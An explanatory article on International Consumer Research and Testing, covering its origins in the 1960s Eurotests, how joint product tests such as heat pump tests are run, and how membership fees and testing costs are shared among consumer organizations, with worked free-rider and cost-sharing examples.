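# International Consumer Research and Testing: how consumer organizations share product tests, and whether AI evaluators could do the same

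## What is International Consumer Research and Testing, and why was it formed?

International Consumer Research and Testing (ICRT) is a consortium through which national consumer organizations test products together. Its members include Which? in Britain, Stiftung Warentest in Germany and Consumer Reports in the United States. These organizations buy products such as washing machines, televisions and child car seats, pay laboratories to test them, and publish the grades for shoppers. Through ICRT, several members can agree on one method, send the products to one laboratory and split the cost. ICRT took its present form in 1990, more than twenty years after an earlier shared-testing scheme collapsed, partly over how it divided costs. Small organizations that test AI systems can also hardly afford some tests alone, and could in principle share them in a similar way.

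### Comparative tests and why they cost so much

A comparative test applies one method to competing products, and the results are published so that buyers can choose between them. Stiftung Warentest, which the German federal parliament set up in 1964, says that its staff buy products anonymously from retailers and that independent laboratories test them to its specifications. The foundation then grades each product from "very good" to "unsatisfactory" and publishes the findings in magazines that carry no advertising. Anonymous buying matters because a manufacturer that knew a sample would be tested could pick a good one.

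The case for consumer testing organizations has changed little since Peter Goldman (1966) made it in *Consumers of the World*, an article in *The Spectator*. Goldman directed the Consumers' Association, the British body that publishes *Which?*. He wrote that shoppers faced a growing mass of complicated goods, could seldom judge quality by looking, and got little help from advertisements or shop staff, so they pooled their money in consumer organizations "to find out collectively what they could not discover by themselves". A testing organization spreads the cost of tests across its subscribers, and ICRT spreads it further by sharing it among these organizations.

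They need it because testing costs multiply. A tester has to buy every model it wants to grade, and a laboratory has to measure each one on every property that matters to buyers. *Międzynarodowa współpraca organizacji przeprowadzających niezależne porównawcze testy produktów* (Szarek, 2011), a Polish study of how testing organizations cooperate and the fullest history of the subject, says tests have become more expensive because products have more functions and so more parameters to check. Heinz Willnat, who ran Stiftung Warentest's international secretariat, told Szarek in 2010 that including one laundry detergent from a single national market in a joint test cost about €4,000 to €5,000. The average across all products was much lower. According to a 2009 presentation cited by Szarek, ICRT's members together tested about 5,000 products a year for about €6 million, or some €1,200 each, though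 the cost presumably varied widely between products such as hair dyes and washing machines.

Test results also go out of date. A comparative test can take 9 to 18 months, according to *Comparative tests*, from the French engineering reference Techniques de l'Ingénieur, which also calls such tests an asset for "sufficiently powerful" organizations. By the time the results are ready, a mobile phone may no longer be on sale, and a verdict on it is then of little use. For products that change quickly, the members therefore run continuous tests with no formal end, in which the laboratory keeps the same method and adds new models as they reach the shops. This keeps the results current, but the members have to keep paying for testing instead of paying one large bill.

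### ICRT today

ICRT's members, rather than ICRT itself, run and pay for the tests, and each publishes the results in its own magazine or on its own website. In 2011, Szarek described ICRT's role as setting common guidelines, keeping a database of members' planned tests, contracting with laboratories, dividing the costs, sending invoices and arbitrating disputes between members.

ICRT does this work through two companies. ICRT Ltd is a not-for-profit company in the United Kingdom owned entirely by the member organizations, and ICRT GmbH is its wholly owned German subsidiary. Neither can be very large. Endole's *International Consumer Research And Testing Limited*, a summary of company-register data from 2025, lists 31 shareholders, 16 employees at the end of 2024 and net assets of about £958,000. It lists six employees a year earlier, but much of the increase may come from counting the German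 staff for the first time, since the 2024 accounts cover the whole group and the 2023 accounts were those of a small company.

Members hold one of three classes of share, A, B or C, which differ in fees, votes and rights. To hold any of them, an organization must meet the conditions in ICRT's 2021 form, *Application for membership of International Consumer Research & Testing Ltd*. Applicants must act exclusively in the interest of consumers, take no money from anyone advancing a party-political cause and sell no advertising in their publications. They may receive subsidies or sponsorship only if these do not influence their judgement. These rules would make sense for an organization that tests alone, but in a consortium they also protect the other members, because an organization funded by a manufacturer could compromise results that others publish under their own names.

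In November 2025 ICRT reported having more than 30 members, representing consumers in 34 countries. It ran more than 60 large continuous joint tests, along with numerous smaller one-off tests each year, and worked with around 50 independent laboratories. Its largest members had more than five million subscribers or members each, and its smallest had fewer than 10,000. Szarek reported in 2011 that ICRT had 45 members and ran ten continuous tests, along with about 40 large joint tests and 150 small ones. If the two counts cover the same kinds of member, ICRT has lost about a third of its members while putting far more of its effort into continuous tests.

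ICRT's members have continued to run their own tests alongside the joint ones. In 2009, Stiftung Warentest alone carried out 305 tests on 2,116 products, at a time when ICRT's members together ran about 200 joint tests a year, so at least a hundred of its tests must have taken place outside the consortium.

### The first attempts at cooperation

Testing organizations began by exchanging methods. In 1960 five of them, from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Belgium and Australia, founded the International Organization of Consumers Unions (IOCU), now called Consumers International. Under its first articles of association, reproduced on the reference page *Consumers International (CI)*, it was to act as a clearing house for test methods and plans, build an index of independent laboratories in various countries, and promote cooperation in comparative testing. Consumers International's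 *Our Impact* describes the early IOCU as primarily an exchange of information between product testers. The IOCU occasionally also arranged shared tests, in which one member did the practical work for the rest. The Consumers' Association tested men's wristwatches this way between 1960 and 1962.

By 1966 IOCU had 42 members and affiliates from 26 countries, and Goldman reported that year that organizations with little or no interest in comparative testing were multiplying faster than the testers. They worked on legislation, labelling, education and complaints, but had no say in running IOCU, which the testing organizations controlled. The testers also paid 84 per cent of its income. Goldman thought they could afford to because test results were the only consumer information people would pay for. In 1968 IOCU adopted a new statute that dropped regular testing as a condition of membership. Promoting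 joint work on tests became one of eight aims, and according to Szarek, IOCU's activity in the field shrank to an occasional exchange of information.

Meanwhile, consumer organizations from the six countries of the European Economic Community (EEC) had founded the Bureau Européen des Unions de Consommateurs (BEUC) in March 1962 to speak for consumers in Brussels. BEUC soon also tried to go beyond exchanging methods by running joint tests, called "Eurotests", and the British Consumers' Association joined in although Britain was outside the EEC. BEUC and IOCU kept in touch. The Historical Archives of the European Union's *Bureau Européen des Unions de Consommateurs* (2023), a catalogue of BEUC papers, lists a note on a collaboration agreement with IOCU, attached to the minutes of a meeting in May 1964.

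The first Eurotest was on aspirin. BEUC's members chose the subject in 1963 and published the results in 1964. According to BEUC's anniversary booklet, *60 years young, 60 years strong* (2022), they found that quality was similar across countries but prices differed greatly. Newspapers covered the story, and BEUC responded by creating a special fund for more tests, beginning with 35 brands of hand mixers. According to Szarek, BEUC also created the fund because keeping the Eurotest money in a separate account would let it apply to the EEC for help paying for the tests.

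BEUC planned for its Eurotest Committee to write each test programme, the protocol that fixes what a laboratory measures and how, and for one national organization to have the test carried out. It intended to run six joint tests a year, each lasting no more than six months, and eventually to publish a shared magazine. Its members completed only five tests: four in 1964 and 1965, on aspirin, hand mixers, fog lamps and cameras, and one in 1968, on electric irons. Tests of fruit juices, batteries, electric shavers, toothpastes and sun creams never got beyond the planning stage.

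### Why the Eurotests failed

Szarek puts most of the blame on the goods themselves. The EEC had not yet finished building its free-trade area, and shops in one member country stocked very different products from shops in the next. A joint test saves money only on models that several organizations want to grade. Where a French and a German magazine have few models in common, they gain little by sharing a laboratory. Aspirin had been a forgiving subject in this respect, being much the same substance everywhere. Irons and fog lamps were probably harder. (Product ranges still differ between countries, though less than they did then.)

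A related difficulty was that few international technical standards for products existed, so the organization running a test applied its own country's standards. If a Dutch organization tested irons against Dutch standards, for example, an Italian partner would receive accurate results for requirements that did not apply in Italy, and would have to explain this to its readers or leave the results out.

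Most of the organizations had also been testing for only a few years, several were short of money, and some ran comparative tests too rarely to know how to manage one for half a dozen partners. BEUC could not make up for this because it had no paid staff in the 1960s. Its member organizations took turns hosting meetings and shared the work of secretary and treasurer. Szarek also mentions internal difficulties at BEUC but does not describe them.

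The Eurotest rules for sharing costs encouraged free riding, which means benefiting from something shared while leaving others to pay for it. Every participating organization could send in samples and publish the results of the joint test, but each paid only for testing the samples it had sent.

A small example with assumed numbers shows how. Two organizations, one northern and one southern, plan a joint test of ten hand mixers, all on sale in both countries. Testing a mixer costs £100, and publishing the result is worth £70 to each organization in subscriptions and reputation. Each test is therefore worth £140 to the two together, £40 more than it costs, so the joint test is worth doing. They agree that each will send five mixers and pay to test them, and that both will publish all ten results.

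If both organizations keep to the agreement, each pays £500, gets ten results worth £700, and so gains £200. If the northern organization sends its five mixers but the southern one sends none, the laboratory tests only five, and both organizations publish five results, worth £350 to each. The southern organization gains the full £350 because it paid nothing, while the northern one, having paid £500, loses £150.

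| | South sends five mixers | South sends none |
|---|---|---|
| **North sends five mixers** | North +£200, South +£200 | North −£150, South +£350 |
| **North sends none** | North +£350, South −£150 | North £0, South £0 |

Each organization does better by sending nothing, whatever its partner does. If the partner sends its mixers, the organization gains £350 by sending nothing and £200 by sending its own. If the partner sends nothing, the organization breaks even by sending nothing and loses £150 by sending its own. So neither sends mixers to the laboratory, and a test that would have left them £400 better off in total does not take place.

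The trouble can start even when the numbers are less unfavourable. If a result is worth £150 to each organization, either would rather pay the £100 than go without. But each would still prefer the other to pay, because a free result leaves it £150 ahead and a result it has paid for leaves it only £50 ahead. So each waits to see what the other sends, and some mixers miss the deadline and go untested. This second version is closer to what Szarek reports. Organizations that wanted to limit their spending held back products sold in several countries and counted on another organization to pay. With six or seven organizations involved, each had more organizations to wait for.

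The rule did no harm when a product was sold in only one country, because no other organization would have sent it and the one that paid for it was the one that gained. But joint testing saved the least on those products. The charge discouraged organizations from sending samples that several partners could use. Such products were already scarce in the 1960s, and the two causes made each other worse.

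It is hard to judge how much the cost rule mattered. Szarek takes the point from a 1975 handbook of consumer information by Thorelli and Thorelli, and doesn't say how many samples organizations withheld. Some organizations evidently did send in hand mixers, since that test covered 35 brands. Szarek also ranks differences between national markets above every other problem, and even a perfect cost rule would not have made French and German shops stock the same irons. The free riding is best seen as a real design flaw that contributed to the scheme's failure along with other problems. ICRT's members did not repeat this flaw, and by 2011 they were paying according to the results they published, regardless of who had supplied the sample.

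### From three partners to a company

In the autumn of 1969, officials in Brussels began to discuss a much bigger scheme. The EEC's special service for consumer questions proposed a European institute that would carry out comparative tests itself. The organizations that already ran or paid for such tests would not support it. They wanted the Community to help harmonize test methods and procedures, but preferred to keep control of the testing.

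Some of them had already resumed working together on a smaller scale. Szarek dates the revival to 1970, when Stiftung Warentest, the Dutch Consumentenbond and the Belgian Verbruikers Unie jointly tested electric cookers. In another chronology, the Dutch and Belgian organizations began in 1968 with hairdryers, dishwashers, stereo receivers and model trains, and the Germans joined them for a test of hotels in Mallorca. Both may be right, since Szarek describes the cooker test as the start of permanent cooperation and does not rule out earlier one-off tests. If the 1968 date is correct, the Dutch and Belgian organizations were already testing together in the year of the last Eurotest.

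The other chronology says the partners adopted the name European Testing Group in 1972, while Szarek dates the group's founding to 1973. The group was meant to make tests easier to schedule and to align the members' methods. The Eurotests had run into problems with methods, and the new group dealt with them at the start. It also had the advantage that the common market was bringing the same products to shops in more countries, and three partners from adjoining countries had less to reconcile than the whole of BEUC. Szarek does not record how the three split their costs, so it is unclear how much a better cost rule contributed to the revival.

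The group grew quickly, and by 1974 twelve organizations were attending its meetings, some from countries outside the EEC. Its secretariat moved to London in 1982. An inner circle, the "Nucleus Group", brought together the three original partners and the British Consumers' Association. BEUC stayed close to the group and kept some of its records. BEUC's files at the Historical Archives of the European Union include minutes of a Nucleus Group meeting in Vienna in September 1977.

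The members tested together for most of two decades before creating a company of their own at the end of the 1980s. ICRT gives its founding year as 1990, while Endole lists the British company's incorporation as 29 November 1989, probably because the legal paperwork was completed a few weeks before work started. The four organizations of the Nucleus Group took seats on the board, and by 2011 the French Union Fédérale des Consommateurs and Consumers Union, the American publisher of *Consumer Reports*, had joined them. BEUC treats ICRT as the continuation of its Eurotests. Several organizations did take part in both, but ICRT's working habits came from the smaller group that started again after the Eurotests failed.

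Members from outside Europe took part from the beginning. The Hong Kong Consumer Council has belonged since 1990, and Keith Kwok, who heads its research and survey division, credits ICRT with substantial savings and access to other members' technical experience. Some newer and poorer organizations needed outside help to take part. In 2006, ICRT and BEUC set out to bring in consumer groups from Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Slovenia, which the Financial Mirror reported would otherwise have lacked the money and know-how. The three-year project cost more than €5 million, of which the European Commission paid over €1.6 million.

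## How does a joint test run, from proposal to publication?

In October 2023 Stiftung Warentest published its first comparative test of heat pumps. Its readers had been asking for one, but heat pumps are expensive and awkward to transport. According to Stiftung Warentest's *Jahresbericht 2023* (2023), a European joint test made the project possible. The foundation graded six air-to-water pumps, which draw heat from the outside air to warm the water in a central-heating system.

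The test was almost certainly the one that the French Union Fédérale des Consommateurs (UFC) runs for ICRT. ICRT first tested air-to-water heat pumps in 2022, according to BEUC's *Product Testing*. In January 2024 ICRT held a workshop on its heat pump tests, where a Stiftung Warentest employee described how readers and manufacturers had reacted to the German results. ICRT staff wrote up the discussions in BEUC's *Report on the workshop with consumer organisations on the heat pump market* (2024). SOS, a small Slovak consumer organization, also used the shared results, arranging a group purchase of heat pumps based on them in 2023.

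Szarek described the stages of a joint test in 2011, drawing mainly on her interview with Heinz Willnat. The members at the 2024 workshop were still following most of these stages, with the help of shared software.

### Finding a subject and partners

Each member decides what it would like to test. Stiftung Warentest draws on market research and on suggestions from readers and staff, and coordinates its plans with other testing organizations. It also submits them to an advisory board, which has six seats each for consumer groups, industry and neutral experts and can object to individual projects. Which? asks its subscribers for ideas and regularly drops products that no longer interest them. Which?'s *Why we test what we test* reports that the organization stopped testing cot mattresses, wine coolers and smart plugs in 2025, and began testing toothpaste, running shoes and wet razors around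 the same time.

A proposal can become a joint test if other members want to test the same product at about the same time. ICRT's database of planned tests helps members find these overlaps. Members choose subjects and agree on a timetable at their annual General Assembly. Between meetings, a Management Committee coordinates the work with help from ICRT's secretariat. For each test, the interested members then set a date and list the participants.

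Many joint tests attract only a few members. Szarek found that some had only two participants and that most groups came from a single region. Stiftung Warentest joins its partners' tests when the products cover enough of the German market. In 2011 the members did not test food quality together, because food differed too much from country to country. That limit seems to have loosened, since ICRT had a working group on food by the end of 2023 and now lists food among the sectors it covers.

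ICRT also works with partners outside the consumer movement. It belongs to Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests new cars, alongside governments and motoring clubs. Crash tests destroy the cars, so most consumer organizations could not afford to run them alone.

### Agreeing on a method

The participating organizations meet and choose one of the group as Supervising Project Officer, to organize the test for the others. Although the role belongs to an organization, one employee may do most of the work. At UFC, for example, Aissam Haddad supervises the air-to-water heat pump test. The Portuguese organization DECOPROTeste supervises air conditioner testing, and a Stiftung Warentest employee leads the camera tests.

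This arrangement saves the other participants much staff time but makes them dependent on the supervisor's timetable. At the workshop, SOS listed getting the test results on time among the main challenges of its group purchase. A small organization that has promised its members an offer by a certain date can do little if the laboratory or the supervisor is late.

All the participants, not just the supervisor, must agree on the test programme before the laboratory starts, because a measurement that one organization considers irrelevant or wrong is of no use to that organization's readers. ICRT provides common rules, including its *Guidelines for Comparative Joint Product Testing* of 1992, and helps members design programmes. Specialists from the member organizations also meet in standing working groups. At the end of 2023, Stiftung Warentest had staff in about a dozen of these, on subjects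 ranging from domestic appliances and children's products to surveys and internet-connected devices.

UFC's programme for air-to-water heat pumps covers efficiency, noise, ease of use and environmental impact, and the laboratory also assesses the installation and the manual. The main measure of efficiency is the coefficient of performance, the heat a pump delivers divided by the electricity it uses. The coefficient usually falls as the air outside gets colder, so testing a pump only on a mild day would be a poor guide to its efficiency in a Slovak January. UFC told the workshop that electricity consumption could differ by about 20 per cent between models.

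Stiftung Warentest's published test also covered the climate impact of each pump's electricity use and refrigerant. Basic Thinking's *Die besten Wärmepumpen im Vergleich* (2023), a German news article about the results, adds that the foundation examined maximum noise levels and how the connected pumps handled their owners' data. Electricity costs for the best and worst pumps differed by several hundred euros a year.

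The participants also choose the laboratory. ICRT signs the contract with it, and ICRT's secretariat handles the invoices and any disputes. The laboratory for air conditioners is IPI, which has tested them since 2005 and has worked with ICRT since 2013.

### Choosing the products

Once the participants have a programme, they need a list of products, and each has to find out what is on sale in its own country. In 2024 they built a common list in an online system called Product Tracker, where each organization proposed models and marked those proposed by others that it also wanted. For air conditioners, a senior market researcher helped organizations that had no contacts at the manufacturers, though they still had to check her information for their own countries.

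Much of this work is checking whether two products are really the same. Manufacturers often sell one product under different names in different countries, a difference that Szarek calls fictitious. They also sell some models in one country but not in another. The air conditioner team treats two models as identical if only the colour differs, and as similar if one has an extra feature such as Wi-Fi. A match saves money because the members can use one set of measurements when they might otherwise have paid for two.

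Sometimes the members cannot tell whether a product is the same in every country. Manufacturers had told them, for example, that heat pumps sold in the United Kingdom differed from those sold elsewhere in Europe because they used a different "water law", the rule by which a pump adjusts the temperature of the heating water to the weather. UFC thought the rule should work the same way in every European country. Some participants did not recognize the term, and they agreed to ask the European Heat Pump Association, an industry body, what it meant. If the manufacturers were right, British readers could not simply rely on measurements of a pump bought in France.

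A member can also add a product sold only in its own country, but it must pay the whole cost of testing it. Even with shared testing, some products go untested. Consumer NZ tests as many products as it can afford and uses its test data to predict scores for some of the others, according to its *About our testing*.

The purpose of a test can affect the list too. The workshop was part of CLEAR-HP, an EU-funded project in which consumer organizations in seven countries arranged group purchases of heat pumps. Nicole Bernefeld, who manages projects at ICRT, advised the participants to pick models that were likely to do well, since these were the ones they would want to recommend. That is sensible for a group purchase, but a magazine using such a list would tell readers less about which pumps to avoid.

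### Buying the samples

The participating organizations obtain the samples, and the Supervising Project Officer collects them and sends them to the laboratory. Which? buys all its own samples and ships them to laboratories around the world. Consumer NZ buys anonymously from the shops its readers use. Participants in a joint test do not all have to buy every product, so an organization can publish results for a machine that a partner bought.

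This matters a great deal for heat pumps. Basic Thinking lists two of the six pumps in Stiftung Warentest's test, a Daikin at €14,900 and a Mitsubishi at €9,050. UFC put the cost of testing at around €5,000, presumably per model, at the 2024 workshop. On these figures, a pump costs about two to three times as much to buy as to test, so the partners save more by sharing the cost of the pumps than by sharing the cost of the laboratory.

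Stiftung Warentest probably wanted partners because of the cost. Buying and testing all six heat pumps would have cost roughly €90,000 to €114,000, if the other four were in the same price range and one of each was enough. In 2023 the foundation spent about €7.3 million on 348 investigations, not counting staff, or about €21,000 on each. Many of these compared financial products and needed no laboratory, so its average product test must have cost more, but six heat pumps would still have been a large expense for one article.

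Buying products anonymously slows testing and sometimes prevents it. Stiftung Warentest's *Jahresbericht 2022* (2022) reports that, in a year of shortages, the foundation tested fewer electric bicycles than planned. Manufacturers would probably have supplied some directly, but the foundation refused to risk receiving hand-picked ones. It also abandoned a test of sunflower oil after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The laboratory needed about 30 bottles of each brand, and the buyers could not explain why they were clearing a supermarket's shelves without revealing whom they worked for.

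Members do talk to manufacturers at other stages. They ask which models are about to enter or leave the market. This gives manufacturers some idea of what members are interested in, but members still choose the models and obtain the samples themselves.

### From measurements to articles

The Supervising Project Officer oversees the laboratory's work, receives its report and prepares the results for the other participants. Manufacturers can object to their results. In the air conditioner test, they receive them every month or after each batch, and rarely contest them.

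The right to object is a useful safeguard because laboratories and the people who instruct them make mistakes. In February 2024 Stiftung Warentest withdrew the "unsatisfactory" grade it had given a smoke detector three years earlier. A court-appointed expert and specialists the foundation had consulted had concluded that the test conditions disadvantaged the product. A similar mistake in a joint test could lead several magazines to publish the same wrong result.

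The supervisor then goes through the results with all the participants at a meeting. The participants share the measurements, but each can change the weighting in a common evaluation database, for instance to make one climate zone count more in a heat pump's overall grade. Each organization then writes its own article and decides which findings its readers need. Shared publications have been rare, though in 1992 the European Commission helped pay for a special issue on cameras and camcorders. The issue was based on a joint test and appeared in eight languages and 13 countries.

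Writing separately takes more work, but the heat pump test shows why members prefer it. Stiftung Warentest's Christiane Böttcher told the workshop that her readers included engineers who wanted technical detail, families with little time, beginners and retired homeowners on tight budgets. Some complained that the article left out how long the pumps would last. Manufacturers queried the noise figures and some differences between the foundation's results and their own claims. SOS, by contrast, used the shared results to choose a pump for its group purchase, negotiated a 25 per cent discount and had to explain an unfamiliar technology to potential buyers. By the time of the workshop, ten households had their systems installed.

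Members also remain responsible for their verdicts after publication. Antivirus software is one of the products that Stiftung Warentest tests jointly, and in March 2022 it withdrew its recent grades for programs from the Russian company Kaspersky. It had found no change in how well the programs protected computers, but it was concerned that the Russian government might force Kaspersky to alter them. The foundation could make this decision for its own readers without waiting for the other members.

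### Continuous tests

A one-off joint test ends once the participants have their results. In 2011, the smaller one-off tests covered products such as winter tyres, running shoes and hair dyes. A continuous test keeps adding new models. In the 2024 air conditioner test, the laboratory could test up to 40 models over the year, in monthly batches, using one sample of each. The cost was about €3,750 per model.

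The main advantage of continuous testing is speed. An ordinary comparative test can take 9 to 18 months, and Stiftung Warentest says a completely new test takes several months even when the foundation hurries. Much of that time is spent planning the test and designing the programme. Those stages aren't needed for a new model in a continuous test, which only has to be bought, measured and checked. The foundation adds the results to an online database soon after the laboratory finishes, instead of waiting for a magazine article.

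Continuous testing suits phones and televisions because manufacturers release new models throughout the year and sell many of them in several countries. Washing machines change more slowly, but members were already testing them continuously in 2011. Continuous testing is useful here because people often replace a washing machine when the old one breaks, so they need results for the models in the shops that week. In 2023, washing machines were the third most popular subject among readers who paid Stiftung Warentest for individual online results, and televisions were sixth.

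Some continuous joint tests cover more than 100 products a year. Stiftung Warentest took part in about ten continuous joint tests in 2023, including tests of smartphones, headphones, routers, child car seats and refrigerators. In 2022, it joined its partners in testing smartwatches and fitness bands for the first time, and it says that sharing the cost allowed it to cover almost the whole market. Not every large member takes part, even when a product suits continuous testing. Stiftung Warentest regularly tests washing machines, but they were not on its list of joint tests in either year.

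A continuous test also builds up a stock of results that members can use when something unexpected happens. During the energy crisis of 2022, Stiftung Warentest's readers wanted to know how to heat their homes without gas. The foundation could not run new tests quickly enough, so it used some that its partners had already done. Which? had tested electric heaters, and the Portuguese partners had worked out at what outdoor temperatures heating with an air conditioner was economical. The stock of heat pump results has also grown. By early 2026 ICRT had tested 20 heat pumps for the CLEAR-HP project, according to BEUC's *How the CLEAR-HP project helped to lead the consumer switch* (2026), and the project's participants could also publish results from an earlier EU-funded project free of charge.

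These results remain comparable only while the method stays the same, which makes a continuous test awkward to improve. In late 2023, UFC added tests at maximum power and tests of internet connections to its heat pump programme, but changed little else so that readers could still compare old and new models. DECOPROTeste made larger changes to the air conditioner programme because the laboratory had new test chambers and the members wanted to measure cooling in more extreme heat and heating in greater cold. The revised test was probably a better guide to how the machines would perform in a changing climate, but the members had to start a new product list. DECOPROTeste's readers could not directly compare the new models with the 56 it had already published results for.

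## Who pays for a joint test, and who decides?

In the year to June 2025, Which? paid ICRT about £1.6 million. According to Which?'s *Annual Report and Financial Statements of the Consumers' Association* (2025), £140,000 was its membership fee and £1,495,000 paid for research and product testing. A year earlier, the fee was £138,000 and research and testing cost £1.6 million. The 2024/25 payments were equivalent to about 14 per cent of Which?'s spending on consumer research that year.

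Each member pays a fee that depends on its class of share and stays the same however many tests it joins. It also pays for testing, and that amount depends on which results it publishes and how large its audience is. Small members pay far less for both and have fewer votes.

### Shares, fees and votes

A new member buys one share and then pays an annual fee. *Application for membership of International Consumer Research & Testing* lists the 2021 prices. ICRT adjusts the fees each year in line with an index. The older figures come from Szarek's 2010 interview with Heinz Willnat.

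| | A members | B members | C members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the share, 2021 | €60,000 | €10,371 | €16 |
| Annual fee, 2021 | €143,424 | €33,032 in Europe, €14,682 elsewhere | €6,000 |
| Annual fee, 2010 | about €115,000 | not reported | about €2,000 |
| Votes in the General Assembly, 2010 | 6 | not reported | 1 |

The A fee was €143,424 in 2021, or about £123,000. Which? paid about £140,000 in 2024/25, so the fee has probably kept rising. B members outside Europe pay less than half the European fee, presumably because shops in their countries stock fewer of the models that European members choose to test.

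Applicants can say which class suits them, but ICRT's board decides. If it could choose freely, a large organization could take a C share and cut its annual fee by more than €137,000, though it would lose some influence. Each A member appoints one director to the board, which makes ICRT's strategic decisions. ICRT asks only applicants for A shares to nominate a director, usually their chief executive or secretary general.

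The rules may have changed since these figures appeared. Companies House's filing history for ICRT includes new articles of association from December 2023.

### Conditions of entry

ICRT's rules on advertising, party money and outside funding apply to all three classes. Applicants must support their answers with their accounts for the past two years, a breakdown of their income and a copy of their main publication, and must say whether they have any business members. Besides being independent, an applicant must carry out consumer research or product testing and try to prevent others from reproducing its advice misleadingly. It also agrees to meet any further requirements the board sets, so the A members' representatives can tighten the conditions without changing the articles.

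Every member needs a graduate in science, engineering or a similar field who speaks fluent English and acts as its main contact for test data. ICRT can provide some of this person's training, but not all of it. The requirement makes sense because members write their own articles from shared measurements, and someone who misunderstood a measurement could easily recommend the wrong product. But for a small organization, the salary could well exceed the C fee.

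These conditions keep some countries out. In 2011 Szarek found that many countries, including Lithuania and Bulgaria, had either no organization that ran independent comparative tests or one that didn't meet ICRT's criteria. Shoppers there could buy many of the products that ICRT's members tested, but had no national member to publish the results.

### Why members cannot give the results away

Members may not publish ICRT's comparative tests free of charge on their websites, in magazines or on social media. Readers must subscribe, pay for each result or at least register. ICRT asks applicants to describe the business model they plan to use.

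This rule makes test results a club good, meaning that many people can use them at once but the owners can exclude those who don't pay. Once a laboratory has tested a washing machine, sharing the result with another reader costs little, but the result is hard to sell if a free copy is available.

Suppose a small member that publishes in English put its washing machine results on an open website. The site might attract many readers, including some British shoppers who would otherwise have paid for a Which? subscription. Which? gets most of its money from subscriptions, so this would be a serious loss, and it would still owe its share of the testing bill. The ban on open publication prevents a member from winning readers at its partners' expense. It also gives outside organizations a reason to join ICRT, because they cannot copy the results from a member's open website.

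The danger is smaller where members publish in different languages or shops in their countries stock different models. But automatic translation has made language less of a barrier, and joint tests concentrate on models sold in several countries.

Some test information reaches people who don't subscribe. A free article on a German news site about Stiftung Warentest's heat pump test gave the names and prices of individual pumps. Which? also licenses businesses to use its "Best Buy" endorsement, so a shopper may learn without subscribing that a product did well. In 2011, according to Szarek, some ICRT members let manufacturers use the members' test results in advertising and others forbade it. Members can keep mainly the details behind a paywall: the full list of models, including the bad ones, and the measurements for each.

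The ban keeps results from some people who would benefit from them but will not pay, even though letting them read the results would cost almost nothing. This is awkward for organizations that exist to inform consumers. Allowing members to require only registration reduces the problem, since readers then give their details instead of money. This probably matters most to members with public funding, which do not depend on selling subscriptions.

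### How ICRT divides the cost

Members pay only for the products whose results they publish. In Szarek's example, a joint test covers 30 washing machines, but only 15 are on sale in one member's country. That member publishes results for those 15 and helps pay only for them.

An organization's share of the cost of joint tests depends on its cost coefficient, which reflects its magazine's circulation or how many people pay for its test results online. In 2010, Stiftung Warentest had a coefficient of 6.0 and Pro-Test, a Polish foundation with a C share, had one of 0.5.

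Szarek describes this rule in words. As a formula, it can be reconstructed like this:

*payment for a product* = *c* × *k* ÷ *K*

Here *c* is the cost of testing the product, *k* is the member's coefficient, and *K* is the sum of the coefficients of all the members that publish the result. A member's bill is the sum of its payments for all the products whose results it publishes. The cost *c* probably includes the price of the sample as well as the laboratory's fee, since Szarek says members share both.

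Suppose a German, a British and a Polish member plan a joint test of 30 washing machines. Each machine costs €1,200 to test, which was roughly the average for ICRT's products in 2009, so the whole test costs €36,000. The German and British members each have a coefficient of 6, and the Polish member has one of 0.5. The German member publishes all 30 results, the British member 20 of them, and the Polish member 15 of those 20.

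All three members publish 15 of the machines. Their coefficients add up to 12.5. For each of these machines, the German and British members each pay €1,200 × 6 ÷ 12.5, or €576, and the Polish member pays €1,200 × 0.5 ÷ 12.5, or €48. The German and British members split the cost of another five machines equally. The German member pays the whole cost of the last ten.

| | 15 machines that all three publish | 5 machines that Germany and Britain publish | 10 machines that only Germany publishes | Total |
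|---|---|---|---|---|
| **German member** | €8,640 | €3,000 | €12,000 | **€23,640** |
| **British member** | €8,640 | €3,000 | – | **€11,640** |
| **Polish member** | €720 | – | – | **€720** |

The German and British members have the same coefficient, but the German one pays about twice as much, only because it also pays for the ten machines that no other member wants.

Dividing the cost product by product fits Szarek's description better than a simpler formula, which would multiply each member's coefficient by the number of results it publishes and divide the whole €36,000 in those proportions. Under the simpler formula, the German member would pay €21,073, the British member €14,049 and the Polish member €878. The British and Polish members would then be helping to pay for machines whose results they do not publish, which contradicts Szarek's description.

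### Products that only one member wants

Szarek mentions separately that a member pays the full cost of testing a product sold only in its own country. This follows from the formula, because *K* equals *k* when only one member publishes a product.

This is much harder on small members. In the example, a member pays €1,200 for a machine that nobody else publishes. That is about twice what the German member pays for a machine all three members share, but 25 times the €48 the Polish member pays. If the German member also published the Polish machine, the Polish member's payment would fall to about €92. But German readers have little use for a machine they cannot buy, so the German member would have no reason to pay the other €1,108.

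Actual prices could be higher. In 2010, Willnat quoted €4,000 to €5,000 for testing one detergent from a single national market, which was at least twice a C member's annual fee at the time. Szarek calls the price prohibitive for C members. Most of them published the results of joint tests without taking part in the testing. A members took part most often, and B members typically joined them with one or two products of their own.

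As a result, readers in small countries could learn a lot about international brands but very little about domestic ones. Szarek points out that this also hurts the better domestic manufacturers, who miss out on the free publicity of a good grade.

### Does it pay to join late?

Under the Eurotest rules of the 1960s, an organization could publish results that others had paid for. ICRT removes the temptation to do this by charging members for the results they publish. If two members of equal size both publish the results for ten hand mixers, each pays half the cost, even if one of them supplied all ten. A member that doesn't publish the results pays nothing, but its readers don't get them.

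A member could still try to save money by staying out of a test and publishing the results later. ICRT allows this for a fee that depends on the member's status. In 2010, C members could publish the results of 10 to 12 joint tests a year for free and paid €1,000 for each additional one. ICRT counted subjects rather than tests, so a C member that published the results of two coffee machine tests in the same year used only one of its free places.

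In the washing machine example, the Polish member pays €720 if it joins at the start. If it waits, it pays nothing if it still has free places, or €1,000 if it has used them up.

Even beyond the quota, waiting is sometimes cheaper than joining. If the Polish member wanted 21 machines at €48 each, joining would cost it €1,008, slightly more than the fee for publishing later. If the German member were its only partner, the Polish member would pay about €92 per machine, and joining would cost it more than €1,000 for 11 or more machines.

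C members therefore had a financial reason to wait, at least for their first ten tests each year. By waiting, they gave up their say in the test programme and the choice of products, and risked publishing results for models that shops no longer sold. Many had neither the money nor the staff to take part anyway.

This costs the other members very little. If the Polish member waits and uses a free place, the German and British members each pay €360 more than if it had joined. They lose that money only if the Polish member would have joined without the free quota.

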